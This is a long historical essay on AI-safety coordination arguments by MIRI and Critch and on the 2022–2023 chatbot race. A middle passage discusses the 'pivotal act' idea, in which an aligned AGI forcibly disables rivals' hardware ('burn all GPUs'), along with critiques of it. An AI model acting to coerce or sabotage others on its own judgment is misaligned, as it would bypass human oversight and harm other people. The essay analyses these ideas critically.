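# The 2022–2023 race among AI laboratories and the case that coordination had failed

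## What MIRI expected of AI developers before ChatGPT

In November 2022 OpenAI, a company in San Francisco, released ChatGPT, a program that answers questions in ordinary prose. Over the next thirteen months OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and a growing number of other companies rushed similar products to market. These products ran on language models, AI systems that learn from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. In 2023 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small American nonprofit, began calling for a worldwide stop to the training of the most capable models. MIRI had warned for years that AI developers would not hold back, and the race seemed to confirm this, but whether it did depends on what MIRI had expected.

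MIRI was founded in 2000 and spent most of its history on research. It was still called the Singularity Institute when the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), about what a safe AI should aim at. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, described the institute's purpose as reducing the risk of catastrophe from an "intelligence explosion". The phrase comes from I. J. Good, who proposed in 1965 that a machine smart enough to improve itself would keep doing so and leave people far behind. Yudkowsky wrote most of the texts discussed below. His colleague Nate Soares, who also appears below, wrote technical papers on decision theory and logical uncertainty that MIRI published in 2015, and later wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) with Yudkowsky.

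Both men worked on alignment, the technical problem of making an AI system pursue what its makers intend, even when it is more capable than they are. Engineers usually correct a system by marking its bad outputs and adjusting it to produce fewer of them. This works as long as a bad output does no lasting harm. A system far more capable than its makers might produce outputs that only look good, or might kill the people marking them. The makers therefore have to train it while it is still too weak to be dangerous and hope that its good behaviour lasts once it becomes strong, which Yudkowsky expects will not happen.

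Solving this takes time, and a careful developer does not control how much time it has. Suppose a laboratory could build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work, but needs two more years to make it safe. If a careless rival is six months behind, the laboratory has only six months, however long it is willing to wait.

Coordination would change this, but the word covers two different things. Voluntary restraint means that developers choose to hold back a model or slow down, alone or by agreement with one another, and it binds only those who choose it. An enforced halt is a stop that governments impose and police, usually under an international agreement, and it is meant to bind everyone. Someone can lose hope in the laboratories and still have hope for governments, or the reverse. A company's broken promise is evidence about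 voluntary restraint but not much evidence about an enforced halt.

### How many people have to cooperate

In *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a chapter for a collection on global catastrophic risks, Yudkowsky (2008) sorted strategies by how many people must go along with them. (Yudkowsky's draft (2006) is dated 31 August.) A unanimous strategy fails as soon as one person or small group defects. A majoritarian strategy can survive some defectors but needs a movement large enough to win in public policy, which takes decades, enormous effort and luck. A local strategy needs only one group with enough talent and money. He preferred local strategies where they were available, arguing that raising a hundred million dollars is hard but vastly easier than achieving global political change.

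Yudkowsky thought that the kind of strategy AI requires depends on facts about AI, not on what people choose. If many safe AIs can contain a few dangerous ones, it is enough for most AIs to be safe. Most researchers do not want to build a dangerous AI, and legislators could require them to publish their safety strategies or penalise those whose systems cause damage. But a safe majority would not help if a single dangerous AI could wreck the world no matter how many safe ones existed. Yudkowsky wrote that if you keep dealing cards from a deck, you eventually deal the ace of clubs. He thought that case unlikely. His best guess was that the first system to cross some threshold of intelligence would settle the outcome for everybody. One group would then have to solve the problem only once, but on the first try and before anyone else built AI to a lower standard.

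This left little room for slowing AI down. He wrote that speeding up a desirable technology was a local strategy, while slowing a dangerous one was a difficult majoritarian strategy. Halting one altogether, he wrote, tended to require "an impossible unanimous strategy".

That last step is too hasty, because an enforced halt would not require everyone on Earth to agree. Laws against murder don't need murderers' consent, only a majority that can find and stop them. A halt would likewise need a coalition strong enough to coerce the hold-outs and able to spot them before they finish. Whether such a coalition could exist for AI is a hard question.

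### The leaders and those behind them

Thirteen years later, Yudkowsky was more pessimistic. MIRI had said in December 2020 that its main research push had largely failed. In early September 2021, Yudkowsky took questions in a chat room from invited guests, nearly all anonymous. MIRI (2021) published the edited transcript on 11 November as *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*. It opens with Soares's estimate of around 85% odds of AGI by 2070, with a real possibility that some group was only two years from the brink of building it.

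One guest asked whether the outlook was grim for technical or social reasons. Yudkowsky said the reasons were technical. Neither a handful of coordinated projects nor a handful of major governments unwilling to start nuclear wars over AGI could prevent somebody else from building it three months or two years later. The guest replied that this sounded like a coordination failure by all of humanity. Yudkowsky said he had not been considering a humanity with a telepathic hivemind. He had written fiction about a world that shut down its computing industry, but he said Earth was never going to do that. He concluded that "relative to remotely plausible levels of future coordination, we have a technical problem."

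His answer therefore relied on a judgement about coordination, since he took it as given that there would be no worldwide halt and called the remaining difficulty "technical". His wording allows for governments that *are* willing to fight over AI, but he gave no sign of expecting any.

He was more hopeful about particular laboratories than his reputation would suggest. He expected DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, to get to AGI first and somebody else to follow within a year. If the second was Anthropic, a company recently founded by former OpenAI staff, he could imagine it also declining to turn its system up to lethal levels. After two years, though, the technology would start to reach Facebook AI Research, home hobbyists, and intelligence agencies stealing code from other intelligence agencies. He did not see how the world survived past that point. None of these people had to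 be malicious. Many would build AGI because it seemed neat or profitable and they did not expect it to destroy anything.

He gave no figures for how restraint becomes less likely as the number of developers grows. For illustration, if each developer independently has a 90% chance of holding back, the chance that all of them do is about 59% with five developers and 12% with twenty. The assumption of independence is weak, because a law or a frightening accident could influence all of them at once, and the number of developers would then matter much less.

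Andrew Critch, another AI safety researcher, reminded Yudkowsky that this kind of pessimism can be self-fulfilling, because people who think coordination is impossible won't attempt it. Yudkowsky responded by adding a preface, in which he wrote that at least some of the top people at DeepMind and Anthropic would rather coordinate than destroy the world, and that he was pessimistic about what happens once the technology has spread beyond them. He added that even then, it is better for the world to end a year later than immediately.

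Eliezer Yudkowsky knew of nothing that would slow the next competitor for more than a couple of years, even in a plausible best case. Security officials might persuade their foreign counterparts that stealing AGI code and running it was as bad as a full nuclear launch. More laboratories might keep their research closed, and groups that each had an AGI might agree not to race. He wasn't sure that any of this could happen in real life, and he thought none of it would save anyone without progress on alignment.

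Yudkowsky liked the idea of using public fear even less. He said it might delay AI development by three months, or two years, while losing a great deal of goodwill, and he asked what the delay would be for. A frightened public might make it impossible to run the one project that could use a breakthrough in alignment, and officials might conclude that their own country had to have AGI first. A guest objected that public hostility had surely slowed the genetic modification of humans by more than three months. Yudkowsky answered that the hostility had pushed the science into other countries and ruled out good uses along with bad ones, so it didn't show that anyone could steer public fear toward a chosen end. That is a fair point about steering, but in making it he conceded the guest's point about delay, and they were disagreeing about the value of delay.

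Most of Yudkowsky's practical advice in MIRI's transcript concerned publication. He argued that the time left before AGI is a common resource, which researchers use up for status and salary. Keeping a result internal uses up little time, demonstrating it uses up more, and releasing a paper, the code and finally the trained model uses up more still, while the researcher's prestige rises at every step. Yudkowsky thought it futile to wish that everybody would act against their incentives, so he wanted DeepMind to change them and let researchers who kept discoveries quiet still earn promotion. He also thought it would be useless for laboratories to stop publishing only when AGI was obviously near, because nearly everything a competitor needed would already be public, and the competitor would need perhaps three more months.

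### From the time limit to the pivotal act

In June 2022 Yudkowsky combined these points into a chain of argument in *AGI Ruin*, a numbered list of reasons to expect AGI to kill everyone. He set a low standard for success and would accept an AGI that performed one decisive task with a less than even chance of killing more than a billion people. He did not call alignment impossible, and he thought people would work out which ideas were sound if they had a hundred years and unlimited retries. In points 3 to 7 he argued that they would have neither.

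Yudkowsky's third point is that researchers won't be able to retry alignment after a failure that kills everyone. They can learn a lot from weak systems, whose failures are survivable. But at some stage somebody will run a system capable of killing everyone, for instance one that can design molecular machinery and pay a stranger on the internet to assemble the ingredients. If that system's alignment fails, nobody will be left to correct it. Yudkowsky calls this the first critical try, and he locates most of the danger there.

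In point 4, he argues that the hundred years are not available. People cannot just decide not to build AGI, he says, because GPUs, the chips used to train AI models, are everywhere, and researchers keep improving their algorithms and publishing them. He predicts that two years after the leading actor becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well, followed by weaker actors with ever smaller shares of the world's computing power. If all the powerful actors refrain together, they only postpone the deadline, unless hardware and software progress both stop completely across the whole Earth.

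In Yudkowsky's view, voluntary restraint gains some time, and only a very broad enforced halt would do more. But a delay is useful if it is long enough. In the 2021 discussion, a guest said the threat was that the nearest competitor would be at most *N* years behind, with *N* less than two, while turning an AGI one can build into an aligned one would take longer than *N* years. Restraint among the leaders makes *N* larger. If alignment takes four years and restraint raises *N* to five, there is enough time to align the AGI and prevent the catastrophe. Yudkowsky's dismissal of delay therefore depends on his view that alignment was nowhere near solved and that, as he told the guests, a few more years would be spent on papers about small problems.

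In point 5 of "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities", Yudkowsky argues that a developer can't prevent disaster by building only weak systems, because another developer could still build a dangerous one. He gives the example of a sponge, which is safe, but building one would not stop Facebook AI Research from destroying the world six months later.

In point 6 he concludes that if others will build a lethal AGI and nothing else will stop them, the first developer with an aligned AGI must use it to stop them. He calls this a pivotal act, a single large action that prevents anyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. His stock example is to "burn all GPUs" with tiny machines that the AGI designs. He does not advocate doing this. He offers it as a mild overestimate of the power required, and he chose it because every real candidate he knows of is outside the range of proposals that people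 can respectably discuss.

Point 7 is that no gentler act would be enough. If an action were weak enough for a harmless AI to perform, people could presumably already perform it without AI. They can't, because other actors of about equal strength oppose them. An AI that overcomes that opposition has to do things its makers could not work out, so weakness no longer makes it safe.

The pivotal act and the enforced halt would both leave the world without the means to build a dangerous AI. Governments would enforce a halt with treaties, inspectors and perhaps soldiers, while a laboratory would use its own AI to carry out a pivotal act. The pivotal act was a substitute for a political agreement that Yudkowsky believed nobody would reach, and he would have had little use for it if he had thought one likely.

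Relying on an aligned AI to stop other developers, a job that governments might have done, also adds to the difficulty that Yudkowsky calls technical. An AI that only had to be useful could stay fairly weak, but one that must stop every other developer on Earth has to be so capable that a mistake kills everyone. Yudkowsky acknowledges this when he tests alignment proposals by asking whether they would work on a system able to shut down all the world's GPUs.

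### Whether planning such an act makes the race worse

Critch had objected to this kind of plan in *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022), two months before *AGI Ruin* appeared. He agreed that AGI could cause human extinction, and that if the world let other projects continue after the first safe one, one of them would probably build an unsafe AGI. But he denied that the first developer should therefore shut the others down by force, whether by hacking them, wrecking their hardware or threatening them.

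Critch's main complaint was that the plan does damage long before anyone carries it out. A laboratory with such intentions has to recruit people who will tolerate hostility to the rest of the world. Its neighbours stop trusting it, and eventually its own staff do too. When employees leave and talk, rival laboratories learn that somebody means to destroy their equipment, which gives them a new reason to get to AGI first and to take risks on the way. He thought humanity should develop hardware-destroying tools for emergencies, but that companies building AGI should not be the ones planning to do so.

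Critch also thought the reasoning plainly overlooked that a company with AGI need not do everything itself. Well before building AGI, the company will probably have built other things that influential outsiders had not believed possible. It can show them these things, and they can help to regulate. In a sequel, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), Critch answered *AGI Ruin* directly, arguing that the change humanity needs could come from many companies and states acting piece by piece. His example was an "AI immune system", made up of a much more secure internet and a network of devices that would disable any hardware running a rogue AI. He claimed that such a process was safer and more practical to attempt, but did not promise that it would succeed.

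In the comments on Critch's sequel, Yudkowsky replied mostly with questions. He asked who would run these devices, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what would happen to countries that refused. He explained that he had said "burn all GPUs" to be frank that such things are frightening, and that a vaguer plan only sounds less frightening. This is a good reply to the immune system proposal, which does look like a world police force once one asks who operates it. It doesn't address the complaint about racing. A treaty that lets inspectors disable hardware is also coercive, but it doesn't give one company a reason to fear what another is secretly preparing.

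A commenter on Critch's first essay argued that people who favour pivotal acts are not committing a fallacy but are much more pessimistic about persuading global institutions to act, and that "Humanity should do X" is not a plan. A contributor to *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific* defended the concept on different grounds, arguing that no smooth process leads from 2022 to a good future, so some deliberate and major action has to happen. Critch could accept that, since a treaty is also a deliberate and major action. The remaining disagreement between Critch and the defenders of pivotal acts is a factual one about whether governments and other outsiders will do enough once they have seen alarming capabilities. In the summer of 2022 there was hardly any evidence on this question, but the following eighteen months produced a good deal.

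### What to look for after November 2022

None of these texts is about chatbots, and none contains a forecast that OpenAI would start a commercial rush. They do commit Yudkowsky to some fairly definite expectations:

1. The leading laboratories would be readier to hold back than the ones behind them, and restraint would break down as the technology spread.
2. The number of developers capable of the most advanced work would grow within a couple of years of the leader's getting there.
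3. Staff and companies would go on publishing and releasing, because pay, profit and prestige reward it, and restraint would be rare wherever it cost something.
4. Fear of a rival would push even worried developers to move too early.
5. Public alarm would buy months or a couple of years at most, and governments might well turn it into a reason to build AGI first.
6. No agreement would come near to stopping progress in both chips and algorithms.

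Critch would have agreed with several of these expectations. He was more hopeful about the fifth and sixth, so what governments did in 2023 is better evidence for deciding between the two men's views than what companies did, since a laboratory rushing out a product is consistent with both.

In 2021 Yudkowsky named DeepMind and Anthropic as places where at least some of the top people would rather coordinate, and he expected coordination to break down later, among imitators and thieves. A race started by the leading labs themselves would count against that expectation, but it would also make the situation worse than he had described. He had been harsher about OpenAI, calling its founding idea of openness about the worst strategy available.

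The claim that voluntary restraint eventually fails is harder to test. If a laboratory holds back a finished model and a rival then releases a similar one, that is what point 4 describes. If no rival releases one for a year, Yudkowsky can still say that the deadline has only moved. An episode lasting a few months can't refute the claim, but it can show how long restraint lasted, what the people who tried it lost, and whether anyone else joined them.

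## ChatGPT's release and the chatbot that Anthropic held back

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude, its language model, in the spring of 2022, but chose not to release the chatbot in the months before the race began. OpenAI hurried out a similar product, ChatGPT, on 30 November, and Anthropic opened Claude to the public the following March.

### Why Anthropic waited

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), an essay dated 8 March, briefly explains the delay. Anthropic wrote that it had decided to use Claude for safety research first, and had begun deploying it now that the gap between Claude and the best public systems was smaller. The explanation appears in a passage about capabilities research, meaning work that makes AI better at tasks in general. Anthropic wrote that it mostly keeps such work unpublished because it does not want to speed up progress, and that it tries to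 be careful even about demonstrating its strongest systems.

Elsewhere in the essay, Anthropic argued that the most serious dangers may appear only in very capable models, so safety researchers who work on weak ones may never encounter them. But a company that builds strong models for the sake of safety may hasten the deployment it worries about. Anthropic also warned that rapid progress could set off races in which companies or nations deploy untrustworthy systems. By training Claude and not releasing it, Anthropic could study a large model without adding much to the pressure to race.

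Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, emphasized the risk of a race when he explained the decision to hold back the chatbot on a podcast in February 2026. Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* (2026) reports that the company had worried a release would "kick off an arms race" and leave too little time to build such systems safely. Once somebody else had released a chatbot, he considered the race under way and saw no further reason to wait. He thought the delay had probably gained the world a few months. He also called the decision very expensive, because it cost Anthropic the lead in consumer AI.

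These accounts are compatible, though the second is more flattering and comes from an interested party more than three years later. In 2023 Anthropic gave safety research as its reason and put less emphasis on the race. Outsiders can't tell which mattered more in the summer of 2022.

Anthropic wrote in March 2023 that the gap had become smaller, but not that it had closed. A commenter in an online discussion of the essay *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety* noticed this. An Anthropic employee had told the commenter that the company wanted to stay near the front in capabilities but not at the very front, yet Claude sounded like an advance on anything the public had. In a later discussion, *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, another commenter reported asking Anthropic whether it had a policy against releasing models well beyond the state of the art and being told that it did not. Both remarks are second-hand,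 but they fit Amodei's description of the delay as a "one-time" matter, a decision about one model rather than a standing rule.

### Two weeks in November

Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in *The Atlantic* in November 2023 that word of a rival's chatbot had hastened the launch of ChatGPT. In *The Saga at OpenAI*, Hendrix (2023) interviewed Hao about the article and said that it drew on interviews with ten current and former OpenAI employees.

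A fuller Reuters account appeared in June 2026 as Daily Sabah's *Anthropic vs. OpenAI* (2026). Four people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI had once considered launching a chat assistant in March 2023, alongside its next language model, GPT-4. In mid-November 2022, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, heard rumours of Anthropic's project and told staff to get a chatbot ready as quickly as possible. One of the four recalled the sudden feeling that "we got to ship this in two weeks".

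This is decent evidence, though not conclusive. The four people are anonymous, and the reporters cite no email or memo from that November. Some of the four may also have spoken to Hao and Warzel, in which case the second report confirms less than it seems to. By 2026 the two companies were competing to go public first, which gave insiders a reason to dramatise the rivalry, but this can't explain why the same story had come out in 2023. The evidence is weakest on Altman's motive, because employees would know that a deadline had suddenly appeared but less about why he set it.

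In those two weeks, OpenAI mostly had to put a conversational product around an existing model. ChatGPT ran on GPT-3.5, which many of OpenAI's customers were already using. Some employees had been working on what they called a "super-assistant", and John Schulman, one of the company's founders, had been working separately on a chat interface.

OpenAI staff expected little of ChatGPT. The Verge's *Inside the launch — and future — of ChatGPT* (2024) reports that the company released it as a "low-key research preview", with one blog post and one tweet from Altman. The chatbot made things up, and Liam Fedus, OpenAI's head of post-training when The Verge interviewed him, recalled that it "couldn't even do arithmetic".

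The programmer Willison (2023) reproduced a passage from the *Atlantic* article on his blog. According to the passage, many OpenAI employees with no direct part in the launch, including some who worked on safety, did not realise that it had happened. One employee said that colleagues who did know had started a betting pool on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week. The highest guess was 100,000. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, then tweeted that it had reached a million users within five days.

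The figure of one million users is OpenAI's own count, announced by an executive with an interest in the product's success, and it doesn't distinguish people who came back from people who tried the chatbot once. Hao later spoke of 100 million users in her conversation with Hendrix, but gave neither a date nor a source. The imprecision hardly matters for judging what OpenAI expected, because if Brockman's number is even roughly right, the highest guess in the betting pool was too low by a factor of ten.

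An email from Altman to OpenAI's board, dated 1 October 2022, helps explain why OpenAI hurried to release something it expected few people to use. Willison quotes it from the evidence in Musk v. Altman, a lawsuit in which Elon Musk, an early funder of OpenAI, accused the company of abandoning its charitable purpose. Altman wanted to release a model that people could run on their own computers, about as capable as OpenAI's older GPT-3, "before Stability or someone else does". Stability AI was a company that gave its models away. Altman thought releasing first would discourage others from releasing similarly powerful models and make it harder for new projects to raise money.

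The email concerns a different product and rival, so it doesn't confirm the rumour about Anthropic. But it makes the rumour more believable, because six weeks before the supposed order, Altman was already treating an early release as a way to get ahead of competitors.

Amodei expected the first chatbot to start a race, while Altman expected an early free model to deter competitors. Altman's view is somewhat plausible, since a free model could take customers away from a newcomer. But ChatGPT persuaded other companies that there was a large market to enter. Microsoft and Google soon rushed out chatbots of their own, as Amodei's view would predict.

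### What OpenAI's board knew

OpenAI's unusual structure should have made restraint easier. A nonprofit board governed its commercial arm, and, as Hao told Hendrix, some employees had joined because they believed the nonprofit could stop the commercial work if it had to.

Helen Toner, then a member of OpenAI's board, learned about ChatGPT from screenshots on Twitter, according to her testimony played at the Musk trial in May 2026 (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, The Verge, 2026). She said she was not surprised, because she was used to the board not being very informed. Another former director, Shivon Zilis, testified that the entire board had voiced "extreme concern" that something so big had happened without any communication with the board.

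Both witnesses had some reason to be critical of Altman. Toner was one of the directors who dismissed him in November 2023, days before he returned. Zilis works for Musk's company Neuralink and is the mother of four of Musk's children (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026). Still, they agree on the basic fact, and Toner had no comparable tie to Musk.

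When Musk's lawyer asked Altman in court about the directors' accusations of dishonesty, Altman mostly asked to see the specific testimony or said he wasn't aware of it, according to Gold and Delouya (2026), in *There was a ‘morale boost’ when Elon Musk left OpenAI*. The Mendocino Voice adds that he did not agree with the accusations. He was responding to a general charge, not the particular complaint about ChatGPT. *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Tabios, 2026) reports that Musk lost, but his suit was about OpenAI's change of structure, so the verdict did not settle who told the board what.

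A possible and fairly innocent explanation is that managers thought they were putting a chat window on a model customers already had, and so saw no decision worth bringing to the board. This fits the betting pool and the label. It fits less well with the chief executive having just ordered a product in two weeks to beat a competitor, which was a strategic decision even if the product had flopped.

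Either way, nobody used the board to slow or stop the launch. Zilis complained that the board had not been told, but she did not say it would have stopped ChatGPT if it had known. Still, directors who learn about a release from Twitter cannot weigh its effect on rivals beforehand, and in this case that effect mattered more than anything the chatbot could do by itself.

### Whether the delay was a costly signal

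*Decoding Intentions*, an October 2023 paper by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Toner, compared the two companies' conduct. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), where Toner worked while she sat on OpenAI's board, published the paper. It is mainly about how governments can show what they intend with AI and judge what others intend.

Any company can say that it cares about safety, so the statement alone tells an outsider little. A costly signal is a statement or action for which the sender will pay a price, in politics, reputation or money, if it backs down or fails to make good on its promise or threat. CSET distinguishes four mechanisms:

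- Tying hands: the sender makes a public commitment in front of an audience, for instance to test its models.
- Sunk costs: the sender accepts a cost from the start, such as a large investment in testing facilities.
- Installment costs: the sender takes on a commitment whose price falls due later, such as continuing verification of its systems.
- Reducible costs: the sender pays up front but can win the money back over time, as with investment in models whose workings people can interpret.

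Imbrie, Daniels and Toner counted Anthropic's delay as an installment cost, because the company gave up revenue for as long as it waited. They thought it was trying to improve industry norms, not to gain a larger share of the market later. They argued that by waiting until another company had a similar product, Anthropic showed it was willing to avoid the frantic corner-cutting that ChatGPT seemed to provoke.

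They compared this with OpenAI's system card for GPT-4, which was published with the model in March 2023 and described its risks. Researchers interested in those risks received it well, but it was less effective as a wider signal of commitment to safety because the release of ChatGPT four months earlier had overshadowed it. Imbrie and his co-authors accepted that OpenAI had meant ChatGPT to be inconspicuous, and supposed that it had skipped such detailed testing because GPT-3.5 was already in circulation. They criticized the release for its effect on competitors, which began to speed up or get around their own safety reviews. This looked very much like the race to the bottom that OpenAI had said it wanted to avoid.

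When the board dismissed Altman in November 2023, press reports said that he had objected to the paper. A chief executive would understandably mind a director comparing the company unfavourably with its closest rival in print. Toner was hardly a detached judge either, given how she had learned of the launch. But the comparison rests on public facts and is milder than the quarrel over it would suggest. The passage contains no claim that OpenAI should have done as Anthropic did.

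Another objection to the classification is that a signal needs somebody to receive it. Anthropic explained its delay only in March 2023, when it had already begun to deploy Claude. While it was holding Claude back, it had made no public promise to do so, and it could have changed its mind without hurting its reputation. A nervous competitor could easily mistake a company quietly holding back a finished product for one about to launch it. If the Reuters account is right, OpenAI's managers heard that Anthropic had a chatbot and either didn't hear that Anthropic meant to hold it back or didn't rely on that.

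The size of Anthropic's sacrifice is also doubtful. Amodei now describes it knowing what happened with ChatGPT. In the summer of 2022 nobody knew that a chatbot would attract a million people in a week, and OpenAI's staff did not expect a tenth of that when they launched one. Anthropic probably thought it was giving up something by waiting, but it can't have known that it might be giving up the lead in a huge consumer market. Its decision is therefore weaker evidence of commitment than it would be if Anthropic had known roughly how much it was giving up.

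The delay can still count in Anthropic's favour. Most companies with a new product release it, but Anthropic had a reason to wait and acted on it for months. The delay is better described as evidence about Anthropic's character that was available afterwards than as a signal that could have influenced anyone at the time.

### How much time the delay gained

ChatGPT launched six to nine months after the spring of 2022. Anthropic would have needed some of that time to turn a trained model into a product, so Amodei's "few months" is a reasonable guess if we compare what happened with a world in which Anthropic released Claude as soon as it could.

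If Anthropic had never trained Claude, and OpenAI had kept to the March 2023 date it had once considered, ChatGPT would have appeared three or four months later than it did. On the Reuters account, Claude's existence brought the race forward even though Anthropic held Claude back. This estimate is uncertain, because OpenAI had only considered March and some other rumour might have alarmed Altman just as much. But it suggests a limit to withholding only the release. Yudkowsky had recommended keeping results internal, but news of Claude seems to have leaked as gossip, which may have been enough to hasten ChatGPT's release.

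By Amodei's account, Anthropic's restraint was also conditional. The company was unwilling to release a chatbot first, but felt free to follow once another company had done so. Restraint of this kind, which Yudkowsky called a unanimous strategy, lasts only while every laboratory holds back, and it ended once one company went ahead.

He had not described a leading laboratory defecting first, and it is discouraging that this happened when there were very few laboratories to coordinate. But neither company's account mentions a proposal to wait together. The episode is evidence that one company's unannounced restraint does not hold back another, but it is much weaker evidence about what an agreement would have done.

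### Restraint over a model that nobody feared

Neither company thought its chatbot could do anything terrible. OpenAI's staff knew ChatGPT as a program that made arithmetic mistakes. Anthropic worried about what other companies would do after seeing Claude, and did not claim in either of its explanations that Claude itself was too dangerous to release. The two decisions therefore show how the companies behaved when the harm they feared was indirect, some years away and dependent on other people's reactions.

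This arguably makes Anthropic's choice more impressive. A company that will hold back a harmless model to avoid speeding up the industry should be even more willing to hold back one it considers dangerous. OpenAI's haste would also be less damning, since a firm that rushes out a harmless model can still be careful with a dangerous one. But commercial pressure grows as models become more capable. A model strong enough to be dangerous will usually be worth far more than the chatbots of 2022, and by the time it exists the company may have many more customers and competitors. We can't tell from the events of 2022 which effect is larger.

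On 7 April 2026 Anthropic published a 244-page account of Claude Mythos Preview, another model it held back. It did not intend to release the model to the public because it was so good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in computer systems. *The Deferral Trap* describes how Anthropic instead gave access to selected technology companies, so that defenders could prepare before less careful developers had the same capabilities. This time Anthropic feared the model itself, and it announced its decision publicly and explained its reasons at length. But it was still one company making the decision, and it still assumed that others would catch up.

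Even that case concerns release, while Yudkowsky's first critical try begins when the makers run the system, whether or not the public can ever use it. In 2022 Anthropic kept Claude from the public but continued to run it for its own research. This was a sensible precaution for a harmless model, but with the kind of system Yudkowsky has in mind, the company would have had to avoid running it at all.

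## Microsoft and Google hurry chatbots to market

When ChatGPT appeared, Google had been withholding a similar chatbot from the public for eighteen months, at least twice as long as Anthropic had been withholding Claude. Within weeks, Google's managers ordered their staff to get AI products ready. Microsoft, which had invested in OpenAI and had early access to its models, was already preparing a chatbot for its search engine. Both companies released their chatbots by the end of March 2023, over the objections of some employees who reviewed such products.

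### Why Google had waited

Google announced a chatbot called Meena in 2020 but judged it too risky to release, according to three people who spoke to The New York Times for an April 2023 investigation. Communications Today reprinted the investigation as *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*. In May 2021 Google demonstrated LaMDA, a conversational language model, but did not release it either. The Decoder reports that managers considered such models too unreliable and too prone to social bias.

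When Google employees asked about ChatGPT at a company meeting in December 2022, Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, and Jeff Dean, the head of AI research, replied that Google's own models were just as powerful. Dean said Google faced much more "reputational risk" and was moving "more conservatively than a small startup", according to a CNBC report that Newsio (2022) reposted. Altman could tell people it was a mistake to rely on ChatGPT for anything important, but Google could hardly say that about its search engine.

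Google also had a commercial reason to wait. Grant (2023), in *Google Calls In Help From Larry Page and Sergey Brin for A.I. Fight*, put its search business at $149 billion. Most of that money comes from advertisements shown next to lists of links, and a chatbot that answers the question directly might leave less room for them. Bass (2023), in *Microsoft just unveiled its big play for A.I.*, described Google as trying to work out how to innovate without endangering search and advertising. Before ChatGPT, concerns about harm and revenue were both reasons to wait. After its release, Google seemed to need a chatbot to protect its search business, so only the concern about harm was still a reason to hold one back.

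Pichai has since played down how much ChatGPT changed. Goldman (2025), in *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges*, quotes him as saying that Google would probably have launched its chatbot "maybe a few months down the line", and that the product still had many issues in 2022. This account suits a chief executive whose company came second, since it makes Google look both careful and nearly ready. If he is right, Google had not ruled out a release, and ChatGPT only made it launch a few months sooner. Losing those months still mattered, because Pichai says Google needed them to fix the product.

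The people at Google who reviewed AI for possible harm were already in a weak position when the race put pressure on them. In 2020 the company blocked its leading ethics researchers, Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, from publishing a paper warning that language models could produce abusive and discriminatory text. Both were gone by February 2021, after disputes with the company. More than a dozen current and former employees told Bloomberg that these departures had been a turning point. Bloomberg's April 2023 report on Google's ethics work, reprinted in Insurance Journal as *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), also cites two employees who said that ethics reviews of products were almost entirely voluntary, except for Google's cloud business and sensitive areas such as biometrics and children.

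### The code red

In December 2022 Google's management declared a "code red", calling on all staff to respond to the threat from ChatGPT. Li summarised the first New York Times report on it in *Google at 'code red' over ChatGPT as teams reassigned*. Pichai moved staff from research, Trust and Safety, and other departments to work on AI prototypes and products until a conference expected in May, so some of the people who would normally have looked for problems were helping to build the products.

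Google was still worried about harm. The Times had seen an internal memo about the difficulty of deploying advanced AI without hurting users or society, and one idea was to limit prototypes to 500,000 users. SiliconANGLE's *Report says Google is panicking over threat posed by OpenAI’s chatbot* (2022) adds that Google considered giving early versions to limited numbers of people under lower trust and safety standards, with a warning that the tools could produce false or offensive statements. Under both ideas, Google would release a product it expected to make mistakes, while limiting how many people saw them or how surprised they were.

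The New York Times' *Inside the A.I. Arms Race That Changed Silicon Valley Forever* (2023) reports that on a Friday shortly before Christmas, Kent Walker, Google's top lawyer, told four employees to redo their slides for a meeting on product safety. Pichai, the chief executive, had decided to prepare a slate of AI products immediately. Walker had to win over the Advanced Technology Review Council, a usually cautious group of executives who reviewed such products.

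The paper's earlier investigation, in Communications Today, describes the meeting. Jen Gennai, who directed Google's Responsible Innovation group, attended and later told her staff about it, and the Times reviewed a recording of her account. She said Walker told the executives that AI was the company's priority, asked for their concerns and said "Let's get in line." According to Gennai, some answered that they would maintain safety standards. The recording is good evidence of what Gennai told her staff, but its version of Walker's words depends on her memory.

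Gennai also met with her own group that December. Google scored its products in several categories before release, and Insurance Journal reports that engineers still had to reach 100 percent in some, such as child safety. For "fairness", Google's term for reducing bias, she suggested that a product might not need 99 percent and that "80, 85 percent, or something" could be enough for a launch. Bloomberg did not explain what a point on the scale measured, so it is unclear how bad this was. But it is an unusually plain case of a company lowering a safety threshold to release products faster.

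In January the Times reported, citing two people with knowledge of the meetings, that Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, had returned at Pichai's invitation to review the company's AI strategy. It also reported, citing a slide presentation and two unnamed people, that Google intended to unveil more than 20 new products and demonstrate a search engine with chatbot features within the year.

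The presentation also described a "Green Lane" to speed up product approvals by the employees who check AI for fairness and ethics. Teams developing AI would find ways to conduct some reviews themselves, and Google would "recalibrate" the level of risk it was willing to take. The slides are better evidence of what managers planned than of what reviewers later did, but they came from Google itself and present a change in acceptable risk as part of a plan to move faster.

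Altman wrote on Twitter that "recalibrate" obviously meant "increase", called the development disappointing, and said that OpenAI would accept less and less risk as its models became more powerful. But two months earlier OpenAI had rushed to release the product that prompted Google's plan, and in February he appeared on stage to help Microsoft launch another product.

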